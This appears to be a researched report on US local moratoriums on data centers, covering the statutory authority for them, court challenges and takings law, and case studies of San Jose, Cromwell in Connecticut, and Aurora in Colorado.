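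The city's records mostly support the officials on timing. Of the three data centers on its list of approved projects, the fastest took nearly 15 months to approve. However, the Orchard Parkway application had been pending since 2022, so approval of a pending project was a more realistic worry than approval of a new one. The city can also approve large energy users much faster when it doesn't class them as data centers. It took three months to approve converting a warehouse on Rue Ferrari into a 49 MW research facility, just under the Energy Commission's lower threshold.

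On November 12, Mahan, Cohen and three other council members proposed a pause after all. KQED's *San José Could Pause Data Center Approvals Until New Rules Take Effect* (2026) described it as effectively a pledge to consider no projects until the standards were ready. The council adopted it on November 17 (Menconi, *San Jose enacts temporary data center moratorium*, 2026). The pause addressed Kaufman's concern that projects could be approved before the standards were ready, but it did little for people who wanted time for a cumulative study, which nobody could finish in three weeks.

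The proposed standards would require renewable power, sound dampeners, and either recycled water or low-water cooling. Developers would also pay fees toward affordable housing, according to KQED's *San José Council to Vote on Controversial Data Center Rules* (2026). Earlier proposals included sewer monitoring, which partly addresses Allgood's complaint that nobody had studied whether the treatment plant can remove the chemicals data centers discharge. Mahan called the standards among the strictest anywhere. Residents and environmental groups had already said in October that the draft didn't do enough to protect health and the environment, according to Chu's *San Jose's draft data center development standards fall short* (2026). Espinoza said he had seen none of his group's suggestions in the text.

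Developers, technology companies and labor unions were lobbying too. KQED reviewed the city's lobbying records and found that data centers and other large energy projects were the most-discussed subject in lobbyists' meetings with officials in the second half of 2026.

On December 7, two days after the march, Councilmember Pamela Campos, who had co-signed the mayor's proposal, asked for a further 45-day moratorium. That is the longest first term California law allows for an emergency zoning moratorium. The request needs eight votes on the eleven-member council, which is due to decide on it and the standards on December 8. If the council adopts only the standards, the current pause ends that day.

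## What a moratorium can and cannot do in law

A moratorium is a local law, so a town needs authority from its state to adopt one, and a developer can ask a court to strike it down. The 45-day period that Campos requested in San Jose comes from a California statute on emergency zoning measures. In some other states, a town can begin with a year or more.

### The Morris draft, clause by clause

In March 2026, Mullen, the town planner of Morris, Connecticut, drafted a three-page moratorium on data centers and large battery systems. It has the parts that most moratoriums have.

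The first clause cites sections 8-2 and 8-7 of the Connecticut General Statutes as the legal authority. The Connecticut General Assembly gives towns their zoning powers and lets them act through a commission, and § 8-2 lists what the commission may regulate. The reference to § 8-7 looks like a mistake, because that section deals with appeals to a zoning board, while § 8-3 sets the procedure for changing zoning regulations. The mistake probably does no harm, since the state's courts have found the power to impose a moratorium in § 8-2.

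The commission wants time to study the effects of data centers, to keep any new rules consistent with the town's development plan, and to prevent uses that might not suit farmland and low-density housing. A later clause requires it to study groundwater, noise, fire safety, grid connections and cooling water during the pause, and then to prepare new regulations. If a developer sued, this work program would be the town's best evidence that it was planning rather than stalling.

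Morris defines a data center as a facility "primarily used for the storage, processing, and distribution of digital data." The definition includes buildings that hold only the owner's servers, which San Jose's definition might leave out. It excludes small server rooms that only support another permitted use.

The draft has no size threshold, so it covers anything bigger than an incidental server room. Mattoon sets its threshold in square feet, as did Groton, whose one-year pause applied above 5,000 square feet, according to the AI Now Institute. Montgomery County, Maryland, uses power instead, and its 18-month pause applies to any facility or group of facilities that needs at least 25 MW, S&P Global (2026) reported. Staff can check floor area on a plan, but a power threshold is closer to what residents complain about. Developers can design to just below a power threshold, though, as several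 in California seem to have done with the state's 100 MW limit. Counting a group of facilities together makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting one project into several.

The central clause of the Morris moratorium said no town body could "accept, process, hear, or approve" an application to build or expand a data center, or a request to change the zoning map for one. Imperial County, California, chose a milder version that let staff keep processing applications but not issue approvals, according to inewsource (2026). That can save a developer months, because the paperwork may be ready when the pause ends.

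Morris exempts a data center only if it had all its zoning approvals before the pause took effect. A developer with a half-finished application would have to rely on vested rights, the legal protection some projects have against later rules. An August draft from the Town of Enfield (2026), in New York State, is harsher in that it expressly covers pending applications and would set a penalty of at least $500 a week for a first violation. Unlike Morris, Enfield would let owners apply for a hardship waiver, but they would have to prove, with "dollar and cents" evidence, that the entire property could not earn a reasonable return from any permitted use. Few owners could prove that, but offering the waiver would help the town if an owner sued.

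Mullen's draft set the moratorium at twelve months, though Morris chose two years. The draft allowed extensions "in accordance with applicable law" but named no law or limit, because Connecticut has no fixed limit to cite.

### How long a pause can last

| State | Main authority | Who adopts it | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | C.G.S. § 8-2 | Zoning commission | None fixed; the leading case concerned nine months |
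| Colorado | C.R.S. § 30-28-121 | County board, without a hearing | Six months |
| Colorado | C.R.S. §§ 29-20-101 to -107 | City or county, after public hearings | None fixed; the leading case concerned about ten months |
| New Hampshire | RSA 674:23 | Local legislative body, on the planning board's recommendation | One year |
| Massachusetts | G.L. c. 40A, § 5 | Town meeting or city council, usually by two-thirds | None fixed, but it must be temporary |
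| California | Gov. Code § 65858 | City council or county board, by four-fifths | 45 days, then extensions to a total of two years |

Connecticut's main case on moratoriums is *Arnold Bernhard & Co. v. Planning & Zoning Commission* (Peters, 1984). Westport had stopped taking applications for business development in a 14-acre area for nine months, and an owner there argued that no statute allowed this. The Town of East Hampton's attorney, advising the town on its own pause, cites the case as upholding moratoriums under § 8-2. The case gives less support to a two-year pause across a whole town.

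In *Droste v. Pitkin County*, the Colorado Supreme Court (2007) upheld a pause of about ten months, which the county had adopted after public hearings while it prepared a master plan. The court rejected the argument by landowners near Aspen that the six-month power was the only one local governments had. According to a note in Justia's *2021 Colorado Code* (2021), the six-month rule is an additional power for counties that want to act without a hearing. Aurora's pause is about as long as the one the court upheld.

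New Hampshire has stricter rules about the reasons for a moratorium. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Temporary Moratoria and Limitations on Building Permits and the Approval of Subdivisions*, a town needs "unusual circumstances" that affect its ability to provide adequate services and that require prompt attention. The planning board must describe them in written findings and recommend a remedy. Concerns about fire protection or the town water supply fit this test fairly well, but concerns about regional electricity prices fit it badly because the town doesn't set them. A second moratorium must be based on circumstances that didn't exist at the time of the first. Bow's draft moratorium lasts one year, the longest the law allows, and the town couldn't simply repeat it if the new rules were late.

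The New Hampshire General Court's bill *An Act prohibiting local moratoria and limitations on building permits* (2025) would remove even this power by repealing RSA 674:23, but the statute was still in the state code in August 2026.

Massachusetts has no general statute on moratoriums, so towns adopt them as ordinary zoning amendments. The state attorney general then reviews town by-laws, but not city ordinances. In *Zuckerman v. Town of Hadley* (2004), the state's highest court struck down a limit on the pace of homebuilding because it had no end date. The court accepted that a town could restrict growth temporarily while it planned.

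California sets the most detailed time limits. A city council or county board can adopt an emergency pause without the usual hearings, but it lasts only 45 days. After a public hearing, the council or board can extend it by 10 months and 15 days, and later by another year, according to § 65858 on FindLaw. Each vote needs a four-fifths majority, which is four members of a five-member county board. Richmond and Pittsburg both started with 45 days. Mendocino County did the same in September, and its supervisors scheduled an October hearing on an extension of up to two years, according to Cox (2026), in *Supes Approve 45-Day Data Center Moratorium*.

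### Lack of authority

The simplest way to defeat a moratorium is to show that the local government had no power to adopt it. Texas cities can zone land but Texas counties generally can't, and developers plan to put almost half of the state's future data centers outside city limits, The Texas Tribune (2026) reported. On May 12, the commissioners of Hill County, south of Dallas, voted 3–2 for a moratorium. According to Texas Public Radio's *Hill County drops data center moratorium after lawsuit, adopts new review requirements* (2026), the developer RCM Hill later sued, alleging that officials knew beforehand that they lacked the authority. The company cited the county judge, who heads the commission, as calling the proposal "illegal" during the meeting.

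RCM Hill sued Hill County, Texas, in federal court on May 27 for $100 million over the county's pause on data centers. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) says the company had spent nearly $1 million and 16 months on contracts and approvals for a 1,235 MW data center, so most of the claim was evidently for what the project might have been worth. By June 5 the commissioners had repealed the pause and replaced it with a review procedure. RCM Hill then dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* by WilmerHale, a law firm that advises developers. *Facing a Federal Lawsuit Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause on Data Center* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, argued that the quick repeal appeared to confirm that Texas counties lack the power to impose such a pause. That is probably right, but no judge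 ruled on it, and a small county might also repeal a lawful pause rather than fight a $100 million claim.

Sometimes a local government's own lawyer objects to a moratorium. Logan County, Illinois, adopted a 12-month moratorium in May, but the county's state's attorney declared it invalid without any court involvement. The county board could then resume considering a $5 billion data center from Hut 8 (Olsen, 2026, *Data center moratorium declared invalid*).

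A data center owner in Eagan, Minnesota, claims that the city had no authority to impose its one-year pause on new and expanded data centers. The owner sued in June for $50,000, according to MPR News' *Lawsuit filed against city of Eagan over one-year data center moratorium* (2026). This claim is harder to make in Minnesota than in Texas because Minnesota's planning statute expressly lets cities adopt interim ordinances of up to a year while they study new rules. The owner may therefore have to show that Eagan didn't meet the statute's conditions.

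### Missing findings in Imperial County

A government can have the power to impose a moratorium and still lose in court because it explained its decision badly. This happened in the most important ruling so far on a data center moratorium, over the planned Imperial Data Center.

Under section 65858, officials must make two written findings: that the public's health, safety or welfare faces a "current and immediate threat," and that approving permits would cause it. The California Attorney General's *Urgency Ordinances and Ministerial Approval of Housing Projects* (2023) warned cities that had tried to use the same emergency power against housing that an ordinance is invalid without these findings. In 2019, an appeals court applied the requirements strictly to Huntington Park's pause on new charter schools. The court held that the many inquiries the city had received about opening schools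 were not a threat, according to Perkins Coie's *Possibility of Further Applications for New Charter Schools*.

Imperial County's supervisors adopted a 45-day pause in June 2026 and extended it in July. Trellis' *California Judge Skeptical of County's Data Center Freeze* describes a July 28 hearing at which Sebastian Rucci, who is both the developer and his company's lawyer, called the reason for the pause a "manufactured emergency." On August 21, Judge Jeffrey Jones ruled for Rucci's company in the Imperial County Superior Court's *Tentative Decision* (2026).

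The judge found two faults in the first ordinance. The supervisors had written that permits "may result" in development that conflicted with future rules, when the law required a finding that permits *would* result in a threat. They had also mentioned "concerns regarding adverse effects" near homes and schools without identifying any effect. The July extension fixed part of this by stating that several applications were pending and that staff would have to approve them without a public hearing, and the judge accepted that approvals were imminent. But the supervisors still hadn't identified any harm beyond a conflict with rules that the county was only considering, which the judge found insufficient.

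Jones also wrote that if the county had stated facts showing how the approvals would threaten the public, he would not have reweighed them or decided whether they were true. So the county might have won with a few specific paragraphs about, say, generator exhaust or the water supply. The trial court's ruling doesn't bind judges in other cases, but any California city with a vague moratorium has reason to reread its wording. A city with no application pending, like Richmond in September, may find it especially hard to show an immediate threat, but it also has no developer with much reason to sue.

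Rucci's company won less than it asked for. The judge refused to order the county to process the company's applications in a particular way, and the project still needs an environmental review. On August 31, Imperial County (2026) announced that staff were drafting a new moratorium to address the ruling. Dodd (2026) reported in *Imperial County judge rules on data center freeze* that they were still working on it on September 22. The new moratorium may conflict with § 65858, which allows another emergency pause after one ends only in response to different circumstances. It isn't clear whether that rule applies when a court has set the first pause aside.

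### Pauses aimed at one developer

Courts defer to local officials who are making general rules, but they are more suspicious when officials seem to have adopted one to stop a single applicant. To show this, a developer might point to the moratorium's timing, officials' remarks, better treatment of a competitor, or a promised study that nobody began.

Timing is the easiest of these to show but also the weakest evidence, because a town often learns that its zoning code doesn't mention data centers only when someone proposes one. Cave City, Kentucky, passed a one-year moratorium days after a developer submitted plans for a 1.2-gigawatt campus, according to *Data Center Bans & Moratoriums*, a blog post by the law firm Napoli Shkolnik. The developer has filed two lawsuits. The city could answer that a small town seldom has a reason to write rules for gigawatt campuses before it receives a proposal.

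DC BLOX made a more detailed accusation against Metro, the combined city and county government of Nashville, Tennessee. The company owns about 23 acres near the Nashville Zoo and applied to build a data center there. According to a passage of its lawsuit quoted by Nashville Scene, Metro's legal director said in a June phone call that Metro would do whatever it could to prevent the project. Axios' *DC Blox sues over Metro's data center moratorium* (2026) reported that DC BLOX also complained that Metro kept processing another company's pending data center after the moratorium passed while putting DC BLOX's permits on hold.

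A federal judge dismissed most of the case in October, Akers reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses DC BLOX Lawsuit Against Metro*. Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit* reported that one reason was the company's inconsistency about the kind of property interest it claimed. The dismissal was without prejudice, so DC BLOX can correct its claims and try again. In Imperial County, Rucci's company had also argued that the pause improperly targeted its project, but Judge Jones did not need to decide that. If the phone call in Nashville took place as DC BLOX describes, it could matter as evidence in a later case.

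### Takings and *Tahoe-Sierra*

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. A rule can amount to a taking even if the owner keeps the land. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a regulation that permanently removes all economically beneficial use of land is generally a taking. For lesser restrictions, courts weigh three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): how much money the owner loses, how much the rule interferes with the owner's reasonable investment expectations, and the character of the government's action.

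*Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002) was about which of these tests applies to a moratorium. The agency had stopped nearly all building on environmentally sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months in the early 1980s while it wrote a regional plan. Owners of vacant lots argued that they had lost all use of their land during that time, so the agency automatically owed them compensation under the *Lucas* rule.

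The Court ruled against the Tahoe owners, 6–3. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that courts should not treat the 32 months of a ban as a separate piece of property and ask whether the government had taken all of it. A lot that an owner can't build on for 32 months still has value, he reasoned, because the ban will end. He also worried that if governments had to compensate owners for every pause, officials would rush their planning or give up pauses, and owners would hurry to build before new rules arrived. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, saw little difference between a temporary ban on all use and a government lease of the land, for which the government would have to pay. He also pointed out that governments could easily label a ban "temporary." By his count, the Tahoe owners had been unable to build for almost six years, because a court order extended the ban after the agency's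 pauses ended.

Under the decision, an owner can still challenge a moratorium with a *Penn Central* claim based on the facts of one property, which the Tahoe owners had chosen not to argue. Stevens wrote that pauses of more than a year might deserve "special skepticism," but he set no maximum. He also left room for claims that officials acted in bad faith or imposed one pause after another. The two-year pause in Morris and the 18-month one in Montgomery County are therefore easier to challenge than Cromwell's six months. Mattoon's yearly renewals could raise the problem of repeated pauses if the council never adopts permanent rules.

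Data center developers start with a weaker case than the Tahoe owners in one respect, because a data center moratorium still allows every other permitted use of the land, such as a warehouse or a farm. A claim of total loss therefore seldom fits. Their better argument is about expectations. RCM Hill, for example, had agreed to pay roughly $100,000 an acre for land it wanted only for a data center. But it had contracts to buy the land and didn't yet own it, which makes it harder to say what the county took.

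If a court finds a taking, the government can't avoid paying by repealing the moratorium. Under *First English Evangelical Lutheran Church v. Los Angeles County* (1987), the government owes compensation for the period when the moratorium was in effect, so a quick repeal still limits the amount owed.

Owners in some states may now get into court sooner. In a separate Nashville dispute, Metro had refused to process a building permit application in the normal way. A district judge dismissed the owner's takings and due process claims as premature, but the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary*. The Sixth Circuit covers Tennessee, Kentucky, Ohio and Michigan. The owner still has to prove the claims, but a government in those states can't always defend a freeze by saying it hasn't made a final decision yet.

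None of the developers described here has won compensation from a court for a data center pause. They have won by arguing that a government lacked authority or didn't follow the required procedure. Those claims are easier to prove, but the government can often fix the defect. Before the Nashville dismissal, WilmerHale wrote that the early results might show that hastily adopted pauses are vulnerable. The cases in Texas and Imperial County still fit that view.

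### The arguments over pauses

Local officials usually defend a pause as time to write rules before an application arrives. Chatham County, North Carolina, adopted a 12-month moratorium in February, and board chair Amanda Robertson said it would let the county "properly investigate and plan ahead." Staff were to study the effects, compare other governments' rules and draft new standards. The strongest argument for a pause is that developers will otherwise rush to get projects in before the new rules, as Stevens argued in 2002 and Kaufman argued in San Jose.

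Developers respond that they bear the cost of the delay. Chatham's pause stopped a 750 MW project on land the county had set aside for heavy industry. The company behind it claims to have spent $11 million there, according to North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* (2026), and is asking a court to overturn the pause. RCM Hill argued that even a short interruption threatened its place in a planning process run by ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, and that missing that process could set the project back by a year or more. It also complained of disrupted talks with investors and possible tenants. These are a plaintiff's claims, but grid connections do have deadlines that local governments don't control.

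Developers' more serious charge is that officials use delay as a veto. Eco TIP West's *Complaint* (2026), the lawsuit against Chatham County, accuses the county of deciding "to succumb to community pressure." Some campaigners have made this charge easier to believe. Communities for a Better Environment called Richmond's pause a first step toward a ban, and the AI Now Institute writes that the process may eventually lead to one. A town can properly end a study with a ban if it has the power to adopt one. The developers' objection is stronger when officials have already decided and the study is for show, and stronger still when the developer has to keep paying for land and contracts while it waits.

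WilmerHale advises companies to treat the risk of a moratorium as a normal part of choosing a site. It also suggests that the pause may matter less than the rules a town adopts during it, since those will govern projects for much longer. A town that already knows what rules it wants can skip the pause. In June, for example, the city council of Brawley, in Imperial County, dropped a proposed moratorium and voted unanimously for strict land-use rules on large data centers (Niebla, 2026, *Brawley drops moratorium, unanimously passes strict new infrastructure regulations*).

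## Cromwell, Connecticut pauses the state's largest proposed data center

Cromwell is a town of about 14,000 people on the Connecticut River, south of Hartford. A developer wants to build the state's largest data center there, on land where zoning already allowed one. On December 3, 2026, the planning and zoning commission held a hearing on a six-month moratorium. The moratorium had passed by the next afternoon.

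### The developer and the site

The developer appears to be Global Common, an energy company in Garden City, New York. Its web page for possible partners and buyers, *Connecticut Data Center Project*, doesn't name the town, but it describes land along Geer Street, which runs through Cromwell, and three Enbridge gas pipelines that cross the site. Enbridge has a compressor station in Cromwell.

The site covers 159 acres. The first phase would supply about 40 MW to the computers, and the finished campus would supply 300 MW or more. Cooling and other equipment would need additional power. At 300 MW, the computers alone would use as much electricity as about 240,000 homes. Global Common gives no floor area, but says the completed project would occupy about a third of the site. That is roughly 53 acres, or 2.3 million square feet of land, presumably including buildings, roads and power equipment.

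Fuel cells on the site would supply most of the electricity, using a chemical reaction to make power from natural gas without burning it. The company would use the grid only for offices and some auxiliary equipment, so it wouldn't have to wait years for a large grid connection. It expects to deliver the first phase 18 to 21 months after paying deposits on the equipment.

Global Common says the town gave it a letter confirming that the zoning permits a data center "by right," meaning without a special permit. The commission would still review the site plan, but Connecticut law lets it reject a plan only for failing to meet requirements already in the zoning regulations. The commission therefore had to change the regulations to gain more control over the project.

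The company had that letter by September 29, when it last updated its page. Residents searching the web for Cromwell were unlikely to find the page, and the company gives further details only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. Parents' concerns reached the town's board of education, apparently in November, according to NBC Connecticut.

### What "60 times bigger" means

The 60-fold difference that Pennello reported between the proposed data center and the largest one now operating in Connecticut is probably in power. If so, the existing center draws 5 MW, compared with 300 MW for the proposed one.

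Floor area is a less likely basis for the comparison. Sixty times the floor area of a 100,000-square-foot building would be six million square feet, so the new buildings would need about three stories even if they covered all 53 acres.

The ratio is so high partly because Connecticut's data centers are small. The 99 MW data centers planned in San Jose and Pittsburg would be about 20 times as big as the state's largest, and Cromwell's first phase would be eight times as big. The ratio of 60 applies only to the full project, which Global Common says it may build over several years.

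### The hearing and the vote

Hundreds of residents came to protest, and one listed their concerns to Pennello: "The noise, the air, water, electricity. I mean, everything." At least one person spoke in favor of the project, and a Connecticut Public photograph shows a resident, Nicole Guillet, reacting to that speaker.

Global Common's published plans address two of those four concerns. On air quality, the company says its fuel cells would emit negligible amounts of criteria pollutants, the common pollutants for which the federal government sets air quality standards. This is broadly true of fuel cells and is an advantage over diesel generators or gas turbines. But carbon dioxide isn't a criteria pollutant, and at typical fuel-cell efficiency, a 300 MW plant running all year would emit roughly a million metric tons of it.

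A data center that makes its own power would put little strain on the local grid, but it would still need gas from pipelines that New England also relies on for winter heating and power plants. Global Common has asked Enbridge for guaranteed pipeline capacity under a 20-year contract.

The company gives no figures for water use or noise. Its project would, however, replace a sand-and-gravel business whose trucks use a residential part of Geer Street, and it would preserve open space along the street. Neighbors might value these changes, but the benefit of removing the trucks depends on how many vehicles construction and maintenance would bring.

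The moratorium's purpose could matter if the developer sues. Moritz and Lockhart (2026), in *Cromwell to vote on moratorium to block data center developer*, described the measure as a way to stall the project. Those are the reporters' words, but similar remarks by commission members could help the developer argue that the town had singled it out.

### What the pause does to the project

When Global Common updated its page, it hadn't filed for site plan approval but expected to in early 2027. The pause should delay that filing by about five months if it was planned for January, or about three if it was planned for March.

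The town had a strong reason to act before the company filed. Under section 8-2h of the Connecticut General Statutes, later changes to zoning regulations do not apply to an application that complied with the regulations when it was filed. This vested right is generous because the developer needs neither a permit nor any construction to get it. If Global Common had filed a complete application in November, the commission would probably have had to judge it by the old rules.

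Without an application, the company has a much weaker claim. It reports having only an option to buy two parcels, so a takings claim would have the same weakness as RCM Hill's in Texas. The town's letter may help show that the company reasonably expected to build, but a description of the current zoning isn't a promise that the zoning will stay the same.

The delay could still be expensive. Global Common expected to sign its pipeline contract in October. Pipeline customers usually pay for guaranteed capacity whether or not they use it, although payments normally start only when service begins. A developer that can't pay its deposits to fuel cell and computer suppliers may also lose its place in line to other customers.

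Cromwell's commission controls only part of the project. The Connecticut Siting Council, a state body, decides on most power plants, and state law favors approving fuel cells unless the council finds a substantial adverse environmental effect. The commission's power over the data center itself may be enough to stop the project, since nobody would build 300 MW of fuel cells there without a customer for the electricity.

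### Six months to write the rules

The moratorium should end in early June 2027, or slightly later if the commission set a later starting date. Connecticut zoning changes take effect only after the commission has published notice of its decision, and new data center rules would have to go through the same steps. The latest practical dates, counting back from early June, are roughly these:

| By | What the commission must do |
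|---|---|
| Mid-April | Send the draft to the regional council of governments at least 30 days before the hearing, if it affects a zone within 500 feet of another town |
| Early May | File the text with the town clerk at least 10 days before the hearing, and publish the first of two newspaper notices |
| Mid-May | Hold the public hearing |
| Late May | Vote, with a majority of all members in favor |
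| Early June | Publish the decision before the new rules take effect |

This leaves about four months for study and drafting, but only if the hearing finishes quickly. In Wallingford, the hearing on a data center rule stretched over three months. A hearing that long in Cromwell would have to open in February, so the commission would need a draft by mid-to-late January. The holidays and any search for consultants would take up part of that time.

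Full standards for noise, water and backup power would be hard to write in so few weeks. Requiring a special permit for any data center above a certain size would be simpler. The developer would lose the right to build without one, and the commission would hold a hearing and have more discretion on each project. The commission could add technical standards later, but it would still need some written criteria for granting permits, because an applicant could challenge a refusal that had no basis in the regulations.

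If the commission doesn't finish the new rules before the pause ends, the old rules will apply again. Global Common could then file a complete application the next day, and section 8-2h would protect it from rules passed later. Even a one-day gap could therefore undo most of what the town gained in December.

The commission can avoid a gap by extending the pause, which would need its own notice, hearing and vote. It should decide by the beginning of May whether to do so. A three-month extension would be fairly easy to defend, because it would make the pause only as long as Westport's. A longer one would be riskier if the commission had little work to show for the first six months.

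### Towns that acted without a proposal

Pauses were rare in Connecticut until the summer. As of June 2026, *Connecticut Moratoria*, an online list of local measures, had only two entries, and neither pause was in force. Groton had replaced its pause with permanent rules, and Morris's was still pending. In July, New Haven's plan commission was due to review a 12-month moratorium that would also cover the conversion of existing buildings, according to Hartford Business Journal. In Trumbull, a decades-old data center could be converted into an AI data center despite the two-year moratorium the town passed on September 9, as Pennello (2026) reported in *Trumbull could become home to one of CT’s first AI data centers*.

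The coastal town of East Lyme went further in October, when its zoning commission voted unanimously to ban all data centers indefinitely. The ban took effect on October 24. Moritz and Lockhart reported that nobody had announced even a tentative plan to build one there. Anne Thurlow, who chairs the commission, had said in August that it was "a good thing to ban them until we know more about them," and that the town could always reverse the ban.

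Supporters of a moratorium usually argue that officials need time to learn more. But East Lyme's ban stays in place until the commission votes to remove it, so the commission has no deadline for learning more.

Moritz and Lockhart found in October that pauses and bans had outpaced proposals. Towns may have been overreacting to news from elsewhere, or they may have wanted new rules in place before a developer filed an application, which would usually fall under the old ones. Cromwell, which did have a project, supports the second explanation. Global Common already had its zoning letter when the October article appeared, but a count of formal applications would have missed the project because the company hadn't filed one.

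Acting early also lets officials discuss size limits without a crowd asking about one particular site, but they may ban projects they would have accepted. Groton reduced that risk by surveying large local businesses before setting a size limit, Data Center Dynamics reported. A ban on every data center has to clearly exempt small on-site facilities, or it may cover a hospital's or an employer's computers.

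### Tax breaks and electricity prices

Connecticut towns are resisting an industry that the state tried to attract. A law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2021 let the state exempt a data center from sales and property taxes for 20 years if its backers invested at least $200 million, or for 30 years if they invested at least $400 million. The thresholds were lower in certain zones where the government wanted to encourage investment. Building a data center often costs around $10 million per megawatt, not counting the computers, so even the first phase of the Cromwell project could pass the $400 million threshold for 30 years.

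The property tax exemption matters greatly to towns because property tax is their main source of local revenue. The law required a data center company to negotiate a fee with its host town instead, so the two may discuss money before land use. In 2023, Waterford agreed on payments in place of taxes with NE Edge, which wanted to build two data center buildings beside the Millstone nuclear power plant. According to The Day's *Waterford first selectman addresses concerns about proposed data center* (2023), the town attorney had to explain that the agreement didn't approve the project. First Selectman Rob Brule, the town's chief elected official, called it "the first step" before public meetings and zoning review. Residents could reasonably wonder whether a town that had already negotiated its payments would review the project with an open mind.

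In 2024, Katie Dykes, Connecticut's energy and environment commissioner, urged lawmakers to order a study of whether data centers would raise other customers' electricity costs or make the grid less reliable. Daniel O'Keefe, Lamont's choice to run the economic development department, opposed the study and warned that the state could be left behind.

Lamont has since become more cautious. In September 2026, the governor was open to computing infrastructure but said there was no place in Connecticut for massive data centers (Roman, 2026, *Lamont says no to big data centers in CT*). His position doesn't change any town's zoning, so a town that had relied on it could still have received a by-right application like the one Cromwell was expecting.

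Connecticut's electricity prices, among the highest in the country, have given its towns some protection from data centers. Prices are high for much the same reasons as in Massachusetts, where Klein thought they made hyperscale data centers unlikely. They help explain why Connecticut had seen little hyperscale development by November. That month, Moritz (2026), in *CT makes fuel cells that power data centers. Here's what to know*, noted that two leading fuel cell manufacturers are based in the state.

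Global Common's plan shows how fuel cells could weaken that protection. The company says its net energy cost could be below 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half the 24-cent figure Klein gave for commercial customers in Massachusetts. The estimate depends partly on a subsidy. Connecticut counts fuel cells as a top-tier renewable source even when they run on natural gas, so their owners can sell renewable energy credits. Electricity suppliers buy the credits to meet a state requirement and generally pass the cost on to customers.

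Global Common cites recent credit prices of about $34 per megawatt-hour. At that price, a 300 MW plant running all year could earn nearly $90 million from credits, although so much new supply might push the price down. Electricity customers across Connecticut could end up helping to pay for a data center that barely uses the grid.

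## Aurora, Colorado adopts a pause after months of refusals

Aurora, a city of about 400,000 people just east of Denver, refused a moratorium three times in 2026 before adopting one on November 23. Cromwell had acted before its developer filed an application, but the project that angered Aurora residents was already under review, so a pause on new applications might not have stopped it. The developer gave up the site at about the time the council agreed to the pause.

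### The Trident project and its neighbors

Vantage Data Centers, a Denver company that builds data centers and leases them to large technology firms, wanted to build on 108 acres at 23001 East 48th Avenue, in northeast Aurora. The project, called Trident, would have had two buildings of two stories each, totaling about 860,000 square feet, according to Baxtel's *Vantage*, an industry directory entry. Vantage planned the first building for 2028.

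Trident would have had about two and a half times the floor area of the 99 MW first phase in Pittsburg. At the same power per square foot, which is only a rough guide, it would have needed about 245 MW, roughly what 200,000 homes use.

The site plan's full name was Trident Data Center at Windler. Windler is a new development with housing, near the larger neighborhood of Green Valley Ranch. Residents of both formed a nonprofit, Join Unite, to oppose the project.

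By late September, neighbors were complaining to the city council. One speaker told council members that they too would retire one day, and hoped they wouldn't be "betrayed by developers and government officials," according to *Proposed Trident data center proposal in northeast sparks anger among residents* (Harford, 2026). As in Pittsburg, people were angry at both the city and the developer.

### August's tie vote

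The council had already argued over data centers in general that summer. At a town hall in June, officials said Aurora had nine in operation and five more in development. The city's zoning allowed them only in industrial, airport and office-industrial districts, and in certain mixed-use districts where each one needed a public hearing and the council's approval as a conditional use.

On August 10, the council considered two resolutions. Councilmember Amy Wiles proposed that the city stop accepting data center applications while it wrote rules on where the centers could go and how they must protect their neighbors. Councilmember Curtis Gardner offered an alternative without a pause. It called for a ban on evaporative cooling and for setbacks and landscaped buffers in some areas, and it gave the city manager 35 days to return with recommendations.

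Wiles said her plan would "get things right before we get too far down the road." Opponents worried it would drive away businesses that bring the city revenue. Most of the public comments favored the plan, according to the local newspaper Sentinel Colorado. Speakers brought up both water and electricity, but the council could do little about electricity. The state's Public Utilities Commission and the utility, Xcel Energy, handle that, the television station Denver7 noted.

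Wiles's resolution failed 6–5 after the ten council members split evenly and Mayor Mike Coffman broke the tie against it. Rob Andrews, Françoise Bergan, Gardner, Stephanie Hancock and Angela Lawson also voted no, which leaves Wiles, Alison Coombs, Gianina Horton, Alli Jackson and Ruben Medina in favor. Gardner's resolution passed 7–4. Horton must have voted for both, since the other four supporters of Wiles's resolution voted against Gardner's.

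Denver7 reported that Wiles's pause would have lasted six months, while Sentinel Colorado called it indefinite. Sentinel Colorado also reported that a separate plan for a six-month moratorium had come off the agenda at the start of the meeting. Its account is probably right, because it explains where the six months came from. Some speakers still praised the six-month plan that evening, which would have made the two proposals easy to confuse.

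Coffman said he chose Gardner's plan because of its timeline of about a month. Wiles doubted the plan would produce much. She said in Kiowa County Press' *Aurora decides to regulate, but not ban, data centers* that she wanted larger setbacks and public reporting of energy and water use, but didn't expect the council's majority to agree.

Her doubts about setbacks proved justified. By mid-September, when the 35 days ran out, the council had banned evaporative cooling at future data centers but was still divided over how far the centers should be from homes, according to Sentinel Colorado's *Aurora bans evaporative cooling at future data centers* (2026). The cooling ban addressed the complaint about water without ruling out any site, whereas a setback can make a piece of land useless to a developer.

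### Coffman changes sides

Harford (2026) reported in *Aurora Mayor Coffman seeks to halt Trident data center project* that Coffman said on October 5 he wanted to stop Trident "regardless of the litigation risk" from its developer. The headline attributed the move to public backlash. Coffman's reason for voting against a pause in August had also weakened, because the quick rules he preferred still didn't include a setback.

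The city did risk a lawsuit. Colorado law generally requires a city to judge a site plan by the rules in force when the developer submitted it, unless a newer rule is immediately necessary for public health and safety. Trident's site plan was still under review in October. Gardner's rules applied only to future projects, and Wiles's August proposal would have paused only new applications, so neither was likely to stop Trident. A measure aimed at Trident might have, but Vantage could have cited Coffman's public promise as evidence that the city had singled it out.

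Coffman next called a special meeting to reconsider a moratorium (Harford, *Mayor Coffman calls for special meeting to reconsider Aurora data center moratorium*, 2026). He canceled it on October 19, four days after that report, because he didn't expect an indefinite moratorium to pass without the votes of certain colleagues (Harford, *Mayor Coffman cancels special meeting over Aurora data center moratorium, citing votes*, 2026).

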